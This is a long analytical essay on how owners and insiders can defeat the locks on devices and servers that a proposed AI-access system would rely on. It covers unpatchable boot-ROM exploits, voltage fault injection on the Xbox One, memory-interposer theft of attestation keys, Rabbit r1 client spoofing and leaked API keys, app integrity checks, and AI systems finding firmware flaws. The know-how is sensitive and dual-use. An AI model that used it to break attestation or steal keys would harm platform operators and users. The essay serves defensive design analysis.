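The attacker needs to hold the device, put it into a recovery mode and connect it to a small microcontroller board. The board is necessary because an ordinary computer's USB port can't send the malformed messages. According to the public page for Paradigm Shift's *usbliter8* project, the attack takes about a second. The phone will then start boot software that Apple never signed.

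The affected products include the iPhone XS, XR and 11 families, the second-generation iPhone SE, several iPads and Apple Watches, and the HomePod mini (The Hacker News, 2026). The HomePod mini is the closest of these to the assistant that OpenAI is preparing, because it is a voice-controlled speaker without a screen. Apple can't repair any of them with an update, because the faulty code is part of the silicon. The iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS, as TechSpot points out, but installing them doesn't make it less vulnerable to this attack.

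The flaw does not affect chips from the A14 onwards, apparently because their boot ROM sets up the restricting unit correctly, which keeps the controller's error from reaching anything important. The older A11 is also unaffected, because its software resets the controller's position after every message.

Apple had made the researchers' work harder by adding pointer authentication to the A13. This defence attaches a cryptographic tag to addresses stored in memory so that the processor can detect a changed one. Paradigm Shift found that the boot ROM seemed to tag only some addresses, and got round the defence through a series of smaller corruptions. The published program runs these extra steps automatically, so the defence makes the attack almost no harder to repeat.

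### What a restart undoes

Press reports and the researchers differ on whether the changes last. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that the attack installs a handler that "survives a device restart", and TechSpot wrote that altered firmware survives reboots. But on its project page, Paradigm Shift calls the exploit "tethered", a jailbreaking term meaning that someone has to repeat the attack over a cable each time the device starts. The mechanism supports the researchers' description, because the boot ROM cannot be rewritten and the attack changes only working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At the next normal start, the boot ROM checks signatures again and should refuse altered software.

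This limit is a serious obstacle for a spy who has only ten minutes with someone else's phone and wants the compromise to last. It matters much less to the phone's owner, who can keep the board and repeat the attack after each restart, or leave the phone on.

The attack also doesn't compromise the Secure Enclave, which guards the phone's keys, so an owner can't use usbliter8 alone to copy an App Attest key to another machine. However, SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* quotes the researchers' warning that control of the boot ROM "opens up wider attack vectors" against the Enclave. An owner also may not need to copy the key. The Enclave relies on the operating system to identify apps, so an owner who replaces that system might get the Enclave to sign an altered client's requests. Paradigm Shift demonstrated unsigned boot software, which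 is the first step towards this, but not a false attestation.

The Hacker News found no reports of real-world use of the attack as of June 19, but that was one day after publication, so it is very weak evidence that owners aren't interested. Within a month, Elcomsoft, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, was adding the attack to its product. Its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) describes the original version as limited and awkward to combine with existing software. Elcomsoft published its own improved version for the A12, hoping other developers would adopt it as a standard.

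### checkm8, the precedent from 2019

The previous public attack of this kind, checkm8, appeared in September 2019. It exploits a "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion list the affected chips as the A5 to A11, found in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The attacker needs physical access to the device, and restarting it undoes the changes. The only certain remedy is to replace the device.

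They add that an attacker without the phone's passcode or the owner's fingerprint can't read the data that the Secure Enclave protects. This is valuable after a theft, but it doesn't restrain the owner, who has both the passcode and the fingerprint.

checkm8 is easier to repeat than usbliter8, because on most of the affected chips it runs from an ordinary computer. As SecurityWeek notes, it permanently exposed a generation of iPhones to jailbreaking, in which owners install software that Apple hasn't approved. The flaw also turned out to affect the security chips in some Macs.

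*Tethered jailbreaks are back* (Trail of Bits, 2019), written in response to the checkm8 attack, advised people at risk to move to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. That advice was good for almost seven years, until usbliter8 broke the A12. Together, the two attacks cover every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. Checkm8 became public about two years after the iPhone X went on sale, and usbliter8 nearly eight years after the iPhone XS did. Two flaws are too few to calculate a rate from, and someone may have known about either of them earlier without disclosing it. But the makers of an AI-access device that people will use for seven or eight years should plan for a flaw of this kind.

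### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, to resist attacks by its owner. This makes it a closer test of the AI proposal than the iPhone, which Apple designed mainly to protect the owner. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn their money from games, so they have a strong reason to prevent piracy.

*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) explains that the Xbox team assumed the owner could attach equipment to any connection on the circuit board and imitate any part. The team therefore distrusted anything the processor read from flash storage, the hard drive or even the main memory. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), notes by a firmware company that attended one of Chen's talks, they trusted only the processor itself, because its features were too small to modify economically.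 The goal was to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. They accepted that someone with a semiconductor maker's tools, costing thousands of dollars, could still get in.

That budget made sense for piracy, because nobody gains by spending $600 to avoid paying for a few games. It doesn't carry over to AI, because a fraudster or someone planning an attack may value an unrestricted assistant at far more than the price of ten games. There is no list price to estimate that value from.

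A separate security processor controlled the console's start-up. It recorded a hash of each stage, refused old versions, and made each secret key available only during the stage that needed it. The designers also expected some of their software to fail. *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) describes how they protected each layer separately and changed the keys over time, so that breaking one version wouldn't automatically let an attacker decrypt the next. The exception was the security processor's boot ROM. Everything else depended on it, and nobody could replace it.

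Microsoft therefore kept it very small, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code, and reviewed it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists its other defences, including two kinds of signature, hardware that isolated parts of memory from one another, random delays to make precise timing difficult, and no working debugging connections.

Nobody publicly broke the Xbox One's security until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. The design deserves much of the credit for the delay, but the console probably also attracted fewer attackers than the more popular PlayStation 4. Kotaku reports that the PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one and was considered jailbroken by 2016.

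### How a correct program can fail

Gaasedelen briefly disturbed the chip's voltage while the boot ROM's code was running, a technique called fault injection. The attack did not depend on a mistake in the code.

A processor works in step with a clock. Between one tick and the next, electrical signals pass through a chain of transistors and have to settle on the right answer before the chip stores it. The chip is reliable only while

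settling time at the present voltage < time between ticks.

Transistors switch more slowly when the voltage drops. Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds and a comparison takes 8 nanoseconds to settle. If a short dip in voltage stretches the comparison to 12 nanoseconds, the chip still stores whatever is on the wires at 10, which may be a value left over from an earlier step. The processor might then skip an instruction or jump to the wrong place. If it skips the instruction to stop when a signature is invalid, it will run the unapproved program.

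The code in the chip hasn't changed, so its hash is still correct. A mathematical proof of the code is also still valid, but it applies only to a processor that carries out every instruction, and the real processor failed to do that for a few nanoseconds.

Bliss needs two such faults during one start-up. The first prevents the boot ROM from switching on its memory isolation, and the second diverts the processor into data that the attacker has supplied. Each works about 1% of the time, so if they are independent, the chance that both work is

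0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A console can restart as often as its owner likes. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n,

which is about 63% after 10,000 tries and 95% after 30,000. If each try took one second, 10,000 of them would take less than three hours. An attack that needed a third independent fault with the same odds would take about 12 days on average, and a fourth would raise this to more than three years. Designers can therefore make fault injection much slower by checking important decisions several times in different ways. The gain is smaller if one disturbance can defeat several checks at once.

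These odds apply only after the attacker has found the right timing and strength, which took millions of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that Gaasedelen couldn't observe what was happening inside the console and had to develop new tools to do so. He inferred what was happening from indirect signs such as changes in power consumption.

With both faults, the attacker controls the security processor before it checks any signatures, and can decrypt all the console's firmware and replace any later stage. Microsoft can't patch this, but according to Kotaku the attack works only on the original 2013 model. Microsoft had evidently recognised the danger by the time of the later Xbox One X, because *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against such glitches as one of that model's features.

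Glitch detectors can miss some attacks. Muench (2025) presented five attacks on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller whose maker, Raspberry Pi, had invited researchers to break its security. The chip's detectors measure disturbances at particular places, and the researchers avoided them by using an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a different spot. Later versions of the chip fixed four of the five weaknesses. The fifth lets an attacker read the chip's permanent memory directly with specialised equipment. Chips sold before these fixes still have all five weaknesses.

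Formal methods can help if engineers include faults in the specification. For example, they could prove that the boot ROM never accepts an invalid signature even if the processor skips any one instruction. That proof would not cover an attacker who causes two faults or a different kind of fault. The Xbox team had designed the boot ROM to withstand several glitches from a persistent attacker, but did not anticipate the pair that Gaasedelen found.

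### Attacks on the servers' protected memory

The proposal also relies on trusted execution environments in the data centre for server attestation and confidential inference. In autumn 2025, three research teams announced physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's environments, and one team extended its attack to AI workloads on Nvidia's GPUs.

All three exploit a compromise in how these processors protect memory. Data passes between the processor and separate memory chips, so the processor encrypts it on the way out. Intel's earlier design for small protected programs also detected whether anyone had altered the stored data or replaced it with an old copy. Doing this for hundreds of gigabytes would be slow, so the server versions gave up much of that protection. They also encrypt deterministically, which means that

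ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can't read the data directly, but can tell when a value repeats. If a secret calculation writes one of a small number of possible values, the watcher can match the encrypted values to the originals and gradually work out the secret.

In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald, Verbauwhede and colleagues built a device for about $50 that sits between the processor and DDR4, an older type of memory. It behaves normally during start-up checks and later redirects the processor's reads and writes to a different location. On Intel's SGX, it gave the researchers access to protected data in readable form. On AMD's SEV-SNP, it let them defeat attestation, so a customer could receive a good report about an altered virtual machine.

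*WireTap*, by Seto, Duran, Amer and colleagues (2025), describes a device that records DDR4 memory traffic without altering it. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000. The researchers used it to extract an SGX attestation key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully trustworthy.

Some of the same researchers then attacked systems that use DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues (2025) again spent less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys, including Intel attestation keys, from environments protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing depends partly on the processor beside the GPU, so with a stolen Intel key they could present an unprotected AI workload as protected without breaking Nvidia's chip.

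An attacker needs to open the server, install the device and control the server's ordinary software. A data centre employee or a dishonest cloud company could do all three. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products, and Nvidia cited physical security as part of the defence.

This position is reasonable for a guarded building, where cameras, locks and staff checks can make up for the protections the chip lacks. It is less reasonable for a customer who chose a trusted execution environment to avoid having to trust the building's operator. It would be useless for a phone, because the buyer is the person most likely to attack the hardware.

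The server attacks threaten customers' privacy and the secrecy of the model. They don't give the owner of an AI-access device any new way to misuse the device, but someone who used a stolen attestation key to pose as an approved server might obtain the model's weights and run the model without restrictions.

Apple's arrangement in Google's data centres would resist this kind of attack better than one that relies on Intel alone, because a stolen Intel key would not be enough. An insider who tampered with a server already on Apple's list of approved hardware would avoid some of the obstacles, so physical security still matters there.

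### Breaking one device and stealing a key that works elsewhere

The table compares the attacks by what someone needs in order to repeat them.

| Attack | Access | Cost or equipment | Can an update fix it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | The device and a cable | An ordinary computer for most models | No | Every device with an A5 to A11 chip, one at a time |
| usbliter8 | The device and a cable | A hobbyist's microcontroller board | No | A12, A13 and related watch chips, one at a time |
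| Bliss on the Xbox One | The console's circuit board | Specialised equipment and a great deal of tuning | No | The 2013 model, one at a time |
| *Battering RAM* | Inside the server, plus control of its software | About $50 | No, the memory protection needs redesigning | One server at a time |
| *WireTap* | Inside the server, plus control of its software | Under $1,000 | No, the memory protection needs redesigning | One server at a time, but its stolen key can sign for others |
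| *TEE.fail* | Inside the server, plus control of its software | Under $1,000 | No, the memory protection needs redesigning | One server at a time, but its stolen key can sign for others |

With checkm8, usbliter8 or Bliss, every owner who wants an unlocked device has to attack it themselves or pay someone to do it. If a shop charged $50 per phone, unlocking a thousand would cost $50,000, and each phone would still have its own identity. An AI company could limit each phone's use of its service, or ban those it caught.

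Many people can share the cost of extracting one attestation key. A key that cost $1,000 to extract could serve a thousand people for one dollar each until the manufacturer revoked it, and none of them would need to open a device or even own the right one.

Giving each device its own key doesn't solve this if the service accepts any key that the manufacturer has certified. The keys extracted in *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* each belonged to a single machine, but an attacker could use them to sign for other machines because the verifier checked only that the signature came from a genuine Intel processor. A service can reduce the damage by recording which device each key belongs to and how often the key is used. It could then detect a thousand people sharing one phone's identity, although it might miss five.

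Breaking one device can also help people who never touch it. Bliss decrypts the console's firmware, which other researchers can search for flaws in later versions or models. The same could happen with an AI-access device whose makers keep its software secret. If one owner extracts the code and someone finds a flaw that works over a cable or through an app, other owners could use it without laboratory equipment. The platform owner could patch that second flaw if it was in software and device owners installed the update.

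## Field evidence from AI devices and AI apps

People could bypass the restrictions on the rabbit r1, an early dedicated AI assistant, without laboratory equipment. The start-up Rabbit launched the device in 2024 for $200. Its owner presses a button and speaks, and remote services do nearly all the processing, including running the AI models. The r1 runs Android 13 with a single app on the screen. It came with a locked bootloader and used Android Verified Boot for the later stages of start-up. It therefore had rough versions of two parts of the proposal, a locked device and a model on a server, although its remote services stored data.

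### An ordinary phone in place of the device

Soon after the launch, journalists got hold of the r1's app and ran it on a phone. Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, replied that a copied app could not reach the company's service without the r1's customised operating system. Android Authority's *No, you don't need a 'very bespoke AOSP' to turn your phone* (2024) disproved this with an unmodified Xiaomi phone. The phone completed the set-up as if it were an r1, then answered questions through ChatGPT, identified objects with its camera and played music. Rabbit's web portal recorded the requests.

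An earlier demonstration on a Google Pixel worked until Rabbit apparently blocked that phone's internet address, according to Android Central's *The Rabbit R1 makes the Humane AI Pin look amazing*. Such a block is a weak defence because a phone gets a new address when it joins another network.

The security researcher David Buchanan worked out how the app communicates with the servers. According to his account, as retold in *Jailbreaking RabbitOS* (Howell, 2024), a short program could then replace the r1. Rabbit responded by scrambling the app's code to make it harder to read. Buchanan took this as a challenge and bought a second-hand r1 for £122 to continue.

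This is the altered client, one of the five routes to misuse, and it worked without any attack on the hardware. Rabbit's server evidently didn't require a signed statement from a genuine r1, so the lock on the device protected only the device's own software. People who wanted to use the service under other conditions could ignore the lock.

### The boot flaw and the leaked keys

The r1 also had a broken boot chain. Its MediaTek processor had a boot ROM flaw that had been public since January 2019, as SoS-VO's *Rabbit R1 Hacked Using Old Vulnerability* notes. The flaw was five years old when Rabbit launched the product, and researchers at the news site Cybernews used it to install altered firmware. Heise's *Root vulnerability threatens AI gadget Rabbit R1* reports that an attacker needs physical access to the device and that no patch existed at the time. Allan, in *Going Down a Rabbit Hole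 to Jailbreak the R1*, adds that Rabbit can't fix the flaw. Owners who only wanted to replace the software didn't need the flaw, because Rabbit had left the early boot stages permissive enough for a public tool to work.

Buchanan used the flaw to examine the factory software without changing it permanently. He found that the r1 was recording its precise location, the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and the audio of everything it had said to its owner. Rabbit removed much of this logging while he was writing up his findings. In a security advisory, Rabbit (2024) acknowledged that the buyer of a used r1 could have recovered the device's replies to its previous owner, along with pairing data that gave access to that person's online journal and could trigger actions such as ordering food. The company stopped storing the pairing data on the device, limited what the data could be used for and added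 a factory reset. It had no indication that anyone had used old pairing data to read a journal.

Pairing data is a credential, so this was a small case of credential extraction. The person at risk was the former owner, though, and each theft required another device.

Flaws of this kind are not confined to old or cheap gadgets. In March 2026, Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds* reported that a team from the security company Ledger had recovered the PIN and decrypted the storage of a CMF Phone 1 before Android started. MediaTek said it had sent phone makers a fix in January. The CMF is an ordinary phone, but an AI assistant built from standard parts will have any flaws those parts have.

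Rabbit's more serious failure was in its internal source code, not in a device. On May 16, 2024, Rabbitude, a group of developers who study and modify the r1, gained access to that code. Rabbitude's *rabbit data breach* lists working keys for four outside services that Rabbit's engineers had written directly into the code. The most powerful key was for ElevenLabs, which turned the r1's written replies into speech. Anyone with that key could download every reply any r1 had ever given, and could change or delete the voices of all the devices at once.

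Buchanan confirmed that Rabbit never kept these keys on the r1, so a flawless boot ROM and a formally verified kernel would not have prevented the leak.

Rabbit and Rabbitude disagree about much of what followed. In its security notice, Rabbit (2024) said it learned of the problem on June 25, 40 days after Rabbitude gained access, and immediately began replacing the keys. Rabbitude said the company already knew and had chosen to do nothing. Rabbit blamed the code leak on an employee, whom it dismissed. It also said the stored replies did not identify the customer or include the question, while Rabbitude said some contained personal information. Both statements can be true, because a reply can contain a name or address without being linked to an account.

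Rabbit's first round of replacements missed a fifth key, which was used for sending email. Rabbitude's *rabbit failed to properly reset all keys* describes how the group used this key to email journalists from Rabbit's own addresses, and 404 Media confirmed receiving the messages. Rabbit and Rabbitude dispute whether the key also exposed old emails. Even if it didn't, being able to email customers as Rabbit would have been very useful to a fraudster.

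Rabbit searched its logs and concluded that the only abuse had been the emails, which went to its staff, a few journalists and members of the group. An outside audit later confirmed that Rabbit had revoked every key ever stored in the code, according to the company's *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security*. Rabbit insisted that its security systems had not been breached, since an insider had taken the keys. In 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'*, a Rabbitude researcher named Emily called this a distraction, because "those keys quite simply shouldn't have been hardcoded". Her argument is better, since companies store keys separately from code partly so that an employee who can copy the code doesn't get the keys too.

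The speech key exposed the replies of more than 100,000 customers, by Emily's count, to anyone with an internet connection. A boot flaw exposes only one r1 at a time, because the attacker has to be holding the device. Rabbit could revoke the key within hours, though replacing it briefly interrupted the service. It can't do the same for a flaw in the boot ROM.

The speech key exposed old replies because ElevenLabs kept a history of the text it received. If it had kept nothing, a thief could have disrupted the voices but not read those replies. Rabbit said it intended to turn this history off. A promise of stateless inference therefore has to cover every outside service that handles a request or a reply, not only the server that runs the model.

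### Unlocking the r1 with and without permission

Rabbit has since stopped trying to keep owners out. On its support page, they can put an r1 into developer mode and unlock the bootloader by entering the device's serial identifier and typing a statement accepting that this permanently voids the warranty. They can return to the official software at any time, and Rabbit publishes both its firmware and the source code of its kernel. The company probably gave up little, because owners could already get in and the valuable part of the product runs on servers. Rabbit continues to develop the r1, and its release history lists 2026 updates that brought other companies' AI agents to the device, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

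In July 2026 Doug Belshaw replaced the software on his r1 with LineageOS, an independent version of Android. In *The Rabbit R1 is too cute to be e-waste*, he credits "pointing an LLM at it", meaning that a large language model guided the work. The official unlocking option never took effect on his device, so he used a tool that other owners had built. The new system hung the first time he tried to start it, and several other problems nearly stopped the installation before it succeeded.

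Belshaw wanted a more useful gadget, and he now uses it to play music, take photographs and talk to an AI assistant. His experience is one anecdote, and the model relied on tools and instructions that skilled people had already published. Still, it suggests that device owners no longer have to understand such instructions well to follow them. If a platform owner relies on the difficulty of a published method to keep most people out, that protection will probably weaken.

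### The ChatGPT app's check on Android phones

OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Android does what Rabbit's server didn't, and checks the phone, using Google's Play Integrity.

It isn't clear exactly when the check began. On November 16, 2023, LeBarde (2023) reported on the forum of the phone maker Fairphone that Google's app store listed ChatGPT as incompatible with a phone running LineageOS. The phone was rooted, meaning its owner had taken full control of the system, and it passed Play Integrity's basic level but failed the device level. This may have been a restriction in the store, but later users report that the app itself refused to let them log in.

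Many of those users hadn't modified their phones. *PlayIntegrity Verification failed*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, opens with the diagnosis that ChatGPT required Play Integrity's strong verdict. When Google tightened that verdict in 2025, the app therefore stopped working on phones whose makers no longer updated them. Owners of old but unmodified phones from Oppo, Poco and other makers reported the same error. One person's phone had the latest Android security patch through LineageOS, but the part of the system supplied by the phone's maker was out of date, and Google requires recent updates to both.

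The diagnosis doesn't explain every case. The owner of a recent Xiaomi phone saw the error for a day and fixed it by clearing the app's data. A customer of Teracube, a small phone maker, received a replacement phone that couldn't run ChatGPT because the company's own version of Android 14 failed Google's check. The check is meant to favour secure phones, but in *Play Integrity Verification Failed*, on Teracube's forum, the company recommended using the older Android 13 until it had fixed the certification.

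OpenAI has published very little about its reasons. Its help page *Something went wrong* mentions that rooting or jailbreaking a phone may cause the error, but doesn't explain why the app checks for either. *Minimum requirements for the ChatGPT Android app*, also from OpenAI, lists any Android device with Google Play and version 7.0 or newer, and doesn't mention the check. The most plausible explanation comes from *Consider not requiring Play Integrity for Plus users*, a forum post by a user who objected to the policy. The user says the check makes it harder for bots to abuse the service, and that OpenAI may keep some features off the website because it can't run the same check there. If that is right, the check is aimed at automated relays.

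People whom the app turned away could still use ChatGPT's website. OpenAI suggests logging in through a browser on its help page, and GrapheneOS users gave estimese the same advice on their forum. But the website wasn't a complete substitute. The LineageOS user with the up-to-date security patch lost ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which was one of their reasons for paying for a subscription. Losing voice mode would hardly matter to someone who wants harmful text.

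The forum user who objected to the policy suggested, as a compromise, letting paying customers use the app on unlocked phones. A payment card links an account to a person and makes it expensive to open hundreds of accounts. Requiring payment would deter bulk abuse about as well as a device check might, without excluding people who rely on an independent operating system for security updates.

### Firefox, X and the entrance through an account

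Mozilla adopted a version of this compromise in 2026. It already used Apple's App Attest on iPhones to protect its AI server, and it added a Play Integrity check to Firefox for Android. The check went live with version 149, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and covers AI features such as Smart Window, which sends requests through Mozilla's server to models that other companies run. OMG! Ubuntu's *Firefox for Android's Play Integrity check hits custom ROMs* (2026) explains that people with uncertified phones can still install and use Firefox but may lose some of the AI features.

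Unlike OpenAI, Mozilla gave a reason for using Play Integrity. A developer wrote, in a comment quoted in the Privacy Guides forum discussion *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*, that Mozilla doesn't want bots to misuse its costly servers. It therefore asks for a Mozilla account and uses the signal from Android only when the user doesn't have one. An account is always sufficient, so a person with an unlocked phone can sign in instead.

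Someone planning misuse can also open an account, which usually costs less than buying a phone. But an account gives Mozilla an identity it can limit or ban, whereas a device verdict contains no record of the person's past behavior. Users lose some privacy because they have to identify themselves to Mozilla. Critics also objected to giving Google a say in who may use an open-source browser. In the Mozilla bug report *Use Android Hardware Attestation instead of Google Play Integrity API*, celenity asked why Mozilla hadn't chosen Android's key attestation instead.

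PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in May 2026 the social network X, whose app is not mainly an AI product, began requiring the strong verdict in version 11.88.0 of its Android app. This stricter rule shut out rooted phones and many old ones. The app told at least one person to sign in on the website instead. Within days, users reported that they could get past the check by logging in with a passkey, a cryptographic replacement for a password. One of them had a Galaxy S9+ that passed only the basic level. The app evidently had a second way to log in that didn't enforce the rule, though X may have closed this gap since, as it had closed earlier ones.

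Websites may not stay open to unapproved devices for much longer. In May 2026 Android Authority reported a warning from the GrapheneOS project that websites, too, were starting to check for approved devices. If AI companies added such checks to their websites, they would close the easiest way around the app checks, but also cut off honest people with old or independent phones, who currently depend on the website.

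### How many apps check the phone

ChatGPT and X are unusual. In *AttestLens* (2026), MacDonald and Herwig measured how many Android apps contain Play Integrity or SafetyNet, the older Google service that Play Integrity replaced. In April 2025, they downloaded 125,421 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive. They chose the most popular apps, apps from four sensitive or relevant categories, and a random sample. They then built small test apps with each service and identified text that remained in the finished program after a tool had scrambled its code. Finally, they searched the downloaded apps for that text.

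| Category | Apps | Contain Play Integrity | Contain only SafetyNet | Contain neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 2.5% | 7.8% | 89.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 90.5% |
| Government | 814 | 2.0% | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| Games | 20,000 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 95.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 2.0% | 7.2% | 90.9% |

Google shut SafetyNet down in January 2025, so apps that still contained only SafetyNet three months later had no working check from Google. MacDonald and Herwig infer that such apps either never depended on the result for anything important or let the user in when no result arrives. An attacker could exploit the second design by blocking the check. Of the 814 government apps, only nine had moved from SafetyNet to its replacement.

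Developers often hadn't chosen to add Play Integrity to the apps that contained it. MacDonald and Herwig decompiled these 7,334 apps and sorted the references to Play Integrity by whether they were in the app's own code or in third-party libraries. Only 341 apps had references solely in their own code, while 2,393 had them solely in third-party libraries, and most of the rest had both. They also found that 1,042 apps included Google's software for the check but apparently never called it.

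The most common library was Firebase Authentication, Google's ready-made login system, which appeared in 3,880 apps. Libraries like this often use the check to protect their supplier's servers from bots, which helps the app only if its users must go through the supplier's service. Firebase App Check, which developers can use to protect access to Google's Gemini models, appeared in only 434 apps.

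The study has no separate category for AI apps, and its sample predates the Firefox check and X's strict rule. It also can't show what a company's server does with an attestation verdict. A bank may ignore a failing verdict, or it may detect rooted phones with another company's tool, which the study's search would miss. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that attestation already guards most sensitive services. Even if a platform owner gave every AI-access device an excellent attestation system, few services might refuse the devices that fail.

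### How much misuse the checks prevented

MacDonald and Herwig repeat Google's suggestion that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use, but they didn't test it. Even if the figure holds for AI apps, it covers only what happens inside the app, not what people do after the app refuses them.

Suppose that a share a of all misuse of an AI service comes through its Android app, that a device check blocks a share b of this, and that a share m of the people it blocks move to the website and continue as before. If each person accounts for the same amount of misuse, total misuse falls by

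a × b × (1 − m).

If half of the misuse comes through the app, the check blocks 80% of it, and three-quarters of the blocked people move elsewhere, total misuse falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10%. If nobody moves, it falls by 40%. Google's figure gives at best a rough value for b, and none of the companies has published the other two values.

Forum threads are good evidence that the check excludes legitimate users, but they don't show how many legitimate users or how many bots it excludes. The people who complain there are mostly honest customers with an old phone or an independent system, because someone running a fraud has little reason to ask OpenAI's support forum for help.

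The type of misuse also affects m. Someone running thousands of automated accounts may depend on a feature that only the app offers, or may find the website's defences make the work unprofitable. The check could deter much of this large-scale misuse. But someone who wants a few harmful answers can ask in a browser, on an approved phone or through an open-weight model.

AI companies could measure the effect themselves. OpenAI, for instance, could relax the check for a random half of the phones that now fail it, then compare how many accounts from each half it later bans for misuse. Counting activity on the website as well as in the app would separate misuse that the check prevents from misuse that it only moves to the website. The comparison would still miss misuse that OpenAI never detects and people who leave for another provider.

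## Experiments with AI that finds security flaws

Belshaw's language model helped him follow instructions that other r1 owners had already published. Newer AI systems also find unpublished flaws, including in the code that starts a computer, and write programs that exploit them. The owner of an AI-access device could use such a system to break the device's restrictions, though the platform owner could use it to find the flaws first.

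### Microsoft's bootloader search in 2025

In 2025 Microsoft disclosed 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders. Eleven were in GRUB2, which commonly starts Linux computers, four in U-Boot and five in Barebox. Microsoft's researchers used fuzzing, automatic code analysis, manual code review and the company's AI assistant, Security Copilot. They asked Copilot to find security problems in GRUB2's code for reading file systems and then to pick the five most pressing. Three were false alarms, one was a bug that could not be exploited, and one was a real vulnerability.

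The real flaw was an integer overflow, which happens when a sum is too large for the space that holds it. Suppose a program stores lengths in one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255. It reads that a file's name has 255 characters, adds one for an end marker, and gets 0 because 256 doesn't fit. It then reserves no memory for the name and copies it over whatever is stored next. A proof of memory safety would rule out this overwrite, but GRUB2 is written in C and has no such proof.

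Copilot then searched the rest of GRUB2 for the same pattern and looked for similar code in other projects. This led the researchers to U-Boot and Barebox, which share code with GRUB2. Microsoft estimated that the AI saved about a week of manual review. The maintainers of all three bootloaders released fixes on February 18 and 19, 2025.

Microsoft considered the U-Boot and Barebox flaws harder to exploit because an attacker would probably need physical access to the device. That requirement gives the maker of an AI-access device little protection, since both bootloaders are common in embedded products and the buyer has unlimited physical access to the device.

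### An 18-year-old flaw in network boot

By 2026, AI systems needed much less help. Google and Anthropic independently used them to find CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their UEFI firmware. This firmware is the first software that runs when a PC or server switches on. The flaw is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk.

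The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) and ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) give most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty length calculation enters the code |
| November 2010 | Developers carry it into the code for IPv6, the newer internet protocol |
| Mid-2023 | The package that contains it no longer has a designated maintainer |
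| January 2024 | Researchers disclose nine other flaws in the same package |
| May 2026 | Google's system finds the flaw |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic's system finds it too |
| October 15, 2026 | EDK II's developers merge a fix |
| October 22, 2026 | They publish an advisory rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10 |
| November 11–13, 2026 | HPE builds corrected firmware for several families of servers |

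Maintainers revised the faulty code four times, auditors reviewed it and fuzzing projects tested it, all without finding the flaw, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. The security firm Quarkslab also missed it, though it found the nine flaws of 2024 during what it called a "cursory inspection" of the package, according to SecurityWeek.

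Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ (2026), offers an explanation for why AI agents catch flaws that older tools miss. Automatic code analysers produce long lists of possible bugs that people have to sort through. Fuzzers find real crashes but don't explain them, so developers can leave them unresolved for months. An AI agent forms a guess about the code, tests it, and describes how an attacker could reach the flaw.

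Google's system, built on its Gemini models, cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach each flaw before an engineer sees it. Anthropic's unreleased research model worked from the source code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions of it for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. The company's researchers checked all of these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

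An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time it is starting that way. The attack can always crash the machine, but to run code on it, the attacker also has to know which build of the firmware it uses. Google's engineers ran code this way in a laboratory and switched off the firmware's signature checks in memory. The machine then started an unsigned operating system while its Secure Boot setting was still on.

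The result is also a problem for attestation, which Google's test didn't cover. The firmware in storage is genuine, so its own measurement is correct. But an attacker who controls the firmware in memory could make it record the measurements of an approved system and load a different one. In the earlier toy example, an exploited bootloader could record 58 and 12 and bring the register to the approved value of 77, whatever software it actually loaded.

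The flaw mainly concerns servers. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, said that computers are not exposed in this way if they start from their own disk or are already running. Phones start from their own storage, and so do nearly all home PCs, although some laptops try the network as a last resort. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) explains that many servers try the network first every time they power on. For the AI proposal, the flaw therefore threatens the privacy of requests and the secrecy of the model more than the lock on the owner's device.

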